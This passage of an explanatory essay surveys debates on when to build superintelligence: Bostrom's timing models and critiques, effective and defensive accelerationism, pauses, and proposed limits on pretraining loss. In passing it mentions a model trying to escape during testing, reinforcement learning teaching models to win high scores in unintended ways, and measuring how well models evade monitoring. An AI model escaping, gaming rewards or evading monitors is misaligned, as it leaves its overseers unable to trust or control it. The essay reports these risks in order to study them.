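Ord calls this *differential progress*, meaning speeding up some kinds of progress relative to others. He is open to it but points out an uncomfortable implication for people who want more progress of every kind. If advancing everything together would be harmful but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing only the remaining parts must be even worse than advancing everything. Ord thinks this could favour moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even delaying science, technology and economic growth.

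It is hard to tell the parts apart in advance. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* gives the example of early nuclear physicists, who might have guessed that their work could lead to powerful explosives, but not to bombs that could destroy whole cities. Proposals for defensive acceleration have the same problem, although a vaccine factory is easier to classify than a discovery in physics.

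## When to build superintelligence

A company that puts safety research first, as in Gan's scenario, still has to decide when to build superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, best known for warning that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people now alive should often accept a high risk of that outcome to get superintelligence soon, because otherwise nearly all of them will die within decades.

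### A risky operation

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, whereas opponents often compare it to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease may die during surgery, but without it a small daily risk of death adds up. The patient might sensibly accept a dangerous operation, or delay it for a while if a better surgeon will soon be available. In this comparison, humanity's disease is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

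The paper takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people now alive. Bostrom leaves future generations and questions such as the moral status of digital minds for later work.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If everybody kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Suppose a launch kills everyone with probability x and otherwise succeeds. It then raises life expectancy if

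(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. At a risk of 95%, for example, nineteen launches in twenty would kill everyone at once. But the twentieth would give everyone 1,400 years, so the average is 70 years, and 70 is more than 40.

That threshold depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If a successful launch gave people only 60 more years, the threshold would be 33%. It also falls if people care less about the distant future, because most of the extra years are centuries away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, Bostrom's medium case, it is 44%. He also accepts that few people would risk immediate death on a coin toss to double their remaining lifespan, so some of his later models give less weight to each extra year in a life that is already long.

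### How long to wait

A choice between now and never leaves out the most obvious alternative, which is to launch later, when it is safer. Bostrom's next model includes it. The risk starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r as safety research advances. People die at a rate m₀ (1/40 a year) before the launch and m₁ (1/1,400 a year) after a successful one. If the launch comes after t years, the average person can expect to live

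(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years. The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. This total is highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

At that point, waiting a little longer would lose as many years through ordinary deaths as it gained through safety. The formula gives these waiting times:

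| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(A yearly fall of 10% means that a risk of 50% becomes 45% after a year.)

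Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls slowly. If it falls quickly, a short wait is enough, and there is little to gain from waiting if it hardly falls at all. In this model, people should launch immediately at a risk of 95%, the most shocking number in the debate about the paper, only if safety research is almost useless, reducing the risk by less than about 0.06% of its value each year.

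The model also overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. At its death rate of 1/40 a year, about 200 million people would die in the first year, while the real number is about 62 million, or 0.75% of the population. Both rates are compatible with an average of 40 remaining years, because most real deaths come late in life. With the real rate in the second row of the table, people should launch when the risk falls to 6% instead of 19%, and starting from 50% they should wait 20 years instead of 9. The best wait would be somewhat shorter than 20 years, since the death rate would rise as today's population aged, but still much longer than Bostrom's.

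The best launch date also differs between people. Someone who is old, ill or very poor has less to lose from an early launch and more to gain, so Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off would shorten the wait. Better medicine would justify a longer wait. If a treatment were going to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting fifty years for safer AI would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years does now.

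### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the model so far, safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to improve fastest just after a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help with their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several years of slower progress, and very little progress after that.

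A delay would therefore be worth far more at that stage than earlier or later. Suppose three months of tests on a finished system would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%. About 15 million people would die of other causes in those months, but the expected number of deaths from the launch would fall by 800 million. If another five years would cut the risk only from 10% to 9%, about 310 million people would die of other causes during the wait, while the expected number of deaths from the launch would fall by 80 million.

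Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until superintelligence exists and then be ready to pause before they put it to full use. In one of his cases, development would normally take five years, but the best time to launch is 1.3 years after the start.

In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and researchers test it as they make it safer. The probability that a system fails each test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. If the risk stayed at 80%, the system would pass three tests less than 1% of the time. At 20% it would pass all three about half the time, and at 10% about three-quarters of the time. Such tests can identify a terrible system, but they don't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan is to decide in advance how to respond to the results, which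 helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

The advice also assumes that a finished AI model is safe while it awaits deployment. But thieves could steal the model, its owners could use it to build a more powerful one, or it could try to escape during testing. If any of these is likely, there is much less reason to finish the model quickly.

### What the model leaves out

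In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In his model, as in Jones's, a 10% risk of extinction is therefore no worse than the certain death of one person in ten. But if one person in ten died, the survivors could raise the orphans and rebuild. This difference is lost in the comparison with surgery, because a failed operation leaves the patient's family and the hospital in place, while a failed launch of superintelligence could kill everyone at once.

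Counting future generations would change the answer even more. Suppose all that matters is whether humanity survives to have a long future, and the yearly risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1%, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration. That 0.1% then replaces the individual death rate in the calculation. If safety research cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year, people should launch when that risk falls to about 0.9%, which takes 38 years from a starting risk of 50%. With the same safety research, the wait was nine years when only people now alive counted. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

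In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the push to go faster abhorrent in the present circumstances. He points out that people now alive also care about future generations, so a model of their interests should include that concern. He also objects that the model mostly counts how well people's lives go, not what they want. He expects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000.

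Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss whether anybody should ask for humanity's consent, as surgeons ask for a patient's consent before they operate. He wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, but not of everyone, since requiring that would amount to a ban.

Bostrom replied to similar criticisms in an online discussion of the paper. He said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and that it helps to work through complicated ethics one part at a time. His earlier papers had mostly taken the other side, and he asked whether critics would condemn those for being one-sided too. People want their children to live long lives, which favours waiting, but they also want their parents to, which favours speed. He added that governments act more as if they cared about their living citizens than as if they cared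 equally about everyone who might ever live.

One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends. This seems right, and it weakens Bostrom's defence. If the future could contain thousands of times as many people as are alive today, their interests would dominate the calculation even if each of them had only 1% of the weight of a living person.

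Other critics said the model ignores outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using AI to rule everyone else forever, and that medical research might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that medical progress would be a reason to wait longer, but noted that such progress had been slow.

He also says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström sees this disclaimer as a way to avoid responsibility for a conclusion that powerful people may take literally. "Swift to harbor" sounds like advice, and a politician may remember the slogan but not that the analysis behind it leaves out everyone not yet born.

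### Effective accelerationism

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs the computing company Extropic, wants faster progress for a different reason. In 2022, under the name Beff Jezos, he and an anonymous co-author published the founding principles of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. They drew on the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to take forms that are good at absorbing and dissipating it. On this view, life is one such form, and civilisation is a more powerful one. Verdon and his co-author concluded that physics favours civilisations that capture more and more energy, and that people should help this process along. They said they had no particular loyalty to biological life, so a future that belonged to machines could count as a success.

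Cautious people often use thermodynamics to argue that order is hard to build and easy to lose, while Verdon uses it to argue that order tends to grow. Both can be true on a planet that absorbs sunlight, as Bunn's calculation illustrates.

The physics behind Verdon's argument includes a result about how likely a change is compared with its exact reverse:

(probability of the change)/(probability of the reverse) = e^(S/k)

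Here S is the total entropy that the change produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. A change that produces a lot of entropy is therefore almost impossible to undo. This applies equally to a growing forest and a burning library, so the formula gives no reason to expect more growth than destruction.

We can't learn from physics which changes are good. Fertiliser helps the algae in a lake capture more sunlight, but most people prefer the lake clear. Even if physics made ever larger civilisations more likely, it would not follow that they should grow as fast as possible, or that any humans would live in them.

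Verdon made a better argument, one that doesn't depend on thermodynamics, in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said society should keep trying many approaches because nobody knows in advance which will work, and that central control of AI would reduce this variety and give a few people too much power. Selection among many variants restored the minimal bacteria's fitness, but only because one cell's failure didn't kill the others. If one company's superintelligence killed everyone, no other company could learn from the mistake.

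According to a listener's notes on Verdon's debate with the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy, *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, Verdon granted that some technologies might need to be banned. If so, he and his opponents disagree partly about whether superintelligence is one of those technologies.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also wants rapid progress, but not in every direction. Buterin (2023) describes three views of the future in *My techno-optimism*. Opponents of technology see safety behind them and disaster ahead, while accelerationists see danger behind them and utopia ahead. Buterin sees danger behind and several paths ahead, some good and some bad. He thinks people have to choose a good path deliberately, because companies that only maximise profit won't find one automatically.

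He calls his approach d/acc, where the d stands for "defensive", "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential". In a follow-up a year later, *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?* (Buterin, 2025), he explained that it means speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves more than those that help them do harm, and technologies that spread power more than those that concentrate it. His examples of progress included open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air, and Community Notes, which lets users of a social network add corrections to misleading posts.

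This is close to Ord's differential progress. Bostrom had proposed a similar idea in 2002, differential technological development, which includes slowing dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones. Buterin puts more emphasis on speeding up protective technologies, because anyone with enough power to stop a technology everywhere could abuse that power. But in the 2025 essay he suggested that, if milder rules proved too weak, the world could prepare a way to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

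Buterin fears concentrated power partly because AI might grow faster than exponentially. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he explained that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratio between the leader and the others stays the same, but if growth is faster than that, the leader pulls further ahead. Suppose two companies have systems with strengths of 1.1 and 1, and each system's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its strength. By the time the weaker system reaches 10, the stronger one has reached 110, so a 10% lead has become eleven to one. Defences such as vaccines and clean air would be little help against a company with that much of an advantage.

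Buterin and Verdon debated on a podcast in March 2026. According to the episode description, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), the central question was whether anyone can steer acceleration. They also discussed whether slowing AI down is realistic or desirable, and whether open-source software would help spread AI's benefits.

Biologists' restraint over mirror bacteria suggests that people can steer technology to some extent, though AI companies have far more to gain by going ahead than those biologists had. Buterin's approach requires less control than a ban, because a government can pay for a vaccine factory without persuading anyone to stop their work. But the approach is harder to apply to AI itself, since the skill used to find the flaw in HAWK can help attackers as well as defenders.

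If destroying is easier than building, protection may need a head start, which supports Buterin's preference for defence. This asymmetry is a problem for Verdon's position only if some of the damage is irreversible, since a society can otherwise learn from its failures and try again. For Bostrom, the asymmetry matters mainly because both launching superintelligence and waiting to launch it can cause irreversible losses.

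### Can a pause do lasting damage?

The usual argument for waiting to build superintelligence is that we can still launch one later, whereas we may never get another choice after launching a hostile one. This is a good argument if we are thinking about humanity as a whole, but for the people who die during the wait, the delay is as irreversible as a failed launch.

Bostrom also lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, might go wrong. Many of these harms would be temporary. For example, a pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one, and a badly written law may create paperwork without improving safety.

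Pausing AI development could do lasting damage in a few ways. Enforcing a worldwide pause might require so much surveillance that it leads to a permanent dictatorship. Research on chips and algorithms might also continue during the pause. If the cost of training a given model halved every year, then after a five-year pause a company could train a model with 32 times as much effective computing power for the same money. AI might then advance in one sudden jump, with no time for people to adapt to each step.

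The pause might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. When the planned launch date arrives, most of the people in charge may again be fairly young and healthy, and so have good reason to wait another few decades. The pause could then outlast the danger that led to it, which would be a kind of hysteresis.

An endless ban is still easier to reverse than extinction, since any later generation could lift it. But if other causes carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, a century of waiting carries a risk of almost 10%. Waiting that long would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction from AI from 50% to 1%, but not if it cut the risk from 12% to 8%.

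The danger also depends on who imposes the pause. If the leading company uses part of its lead to work on safety, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this kind relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and can hardly become permanent, but it can't last long if the lead is only a few months. A government could impose a longer pause but might keep it in place too long or exempt the military. An international ban could prevent companies from moving their work abroad, but it would leave nowhere for development to continue if the ban was a mistake.

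### Measuring and steering the pace

Any advice to speed up or slow down AI assumes that people can tell how fast it is advancing. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed tracking progress by *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

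Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published his own company's figures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. It misses the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports the figures he gave for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general index of AI capabilities:

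| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. It could also have pushed companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to get high scores in ways nobody intended. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes Anthropic's further concern that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

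Developers could also cheat a limit on loss by making a model look less advanced than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would make it worse at predicting ordinary text than it otherwise could be. They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing, and useful as part of a larger set of rules.

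Kaplan prefers to combine several checks, including testing finished models, measuring how well models can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, and letting outside auditors work inside companies. He also wants companies to wait before they use a new model to help build the next one. A calendar is enough to check that a company has waited, so this step doesn't require anyone to measure the overall pace.

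The pace is also hard to measure from inside a company. In November 2026, the research group METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

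The value of a delay depends on how companies use it as well as how long it lasts. In Bostrom's model, a delay helps only because safety research continues during it. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that it used 6% of its research computing power on safety in one week of July 2026. Computing power is an incomplete measure of effort because some safety work needs little of it, but a company that paused everything else could devote far more than 6% to safety.

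Anthropic has begun a small pause of the kind Bostrom finds relatively attractive. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. Anthropic also waits 14 days before letting any new model that advances the frontier help with research on future models, except for safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

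Critics replied that the officials who enforced such a rule would also need oversight, and that the rule would favour large companies that can afford many lawyers. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.
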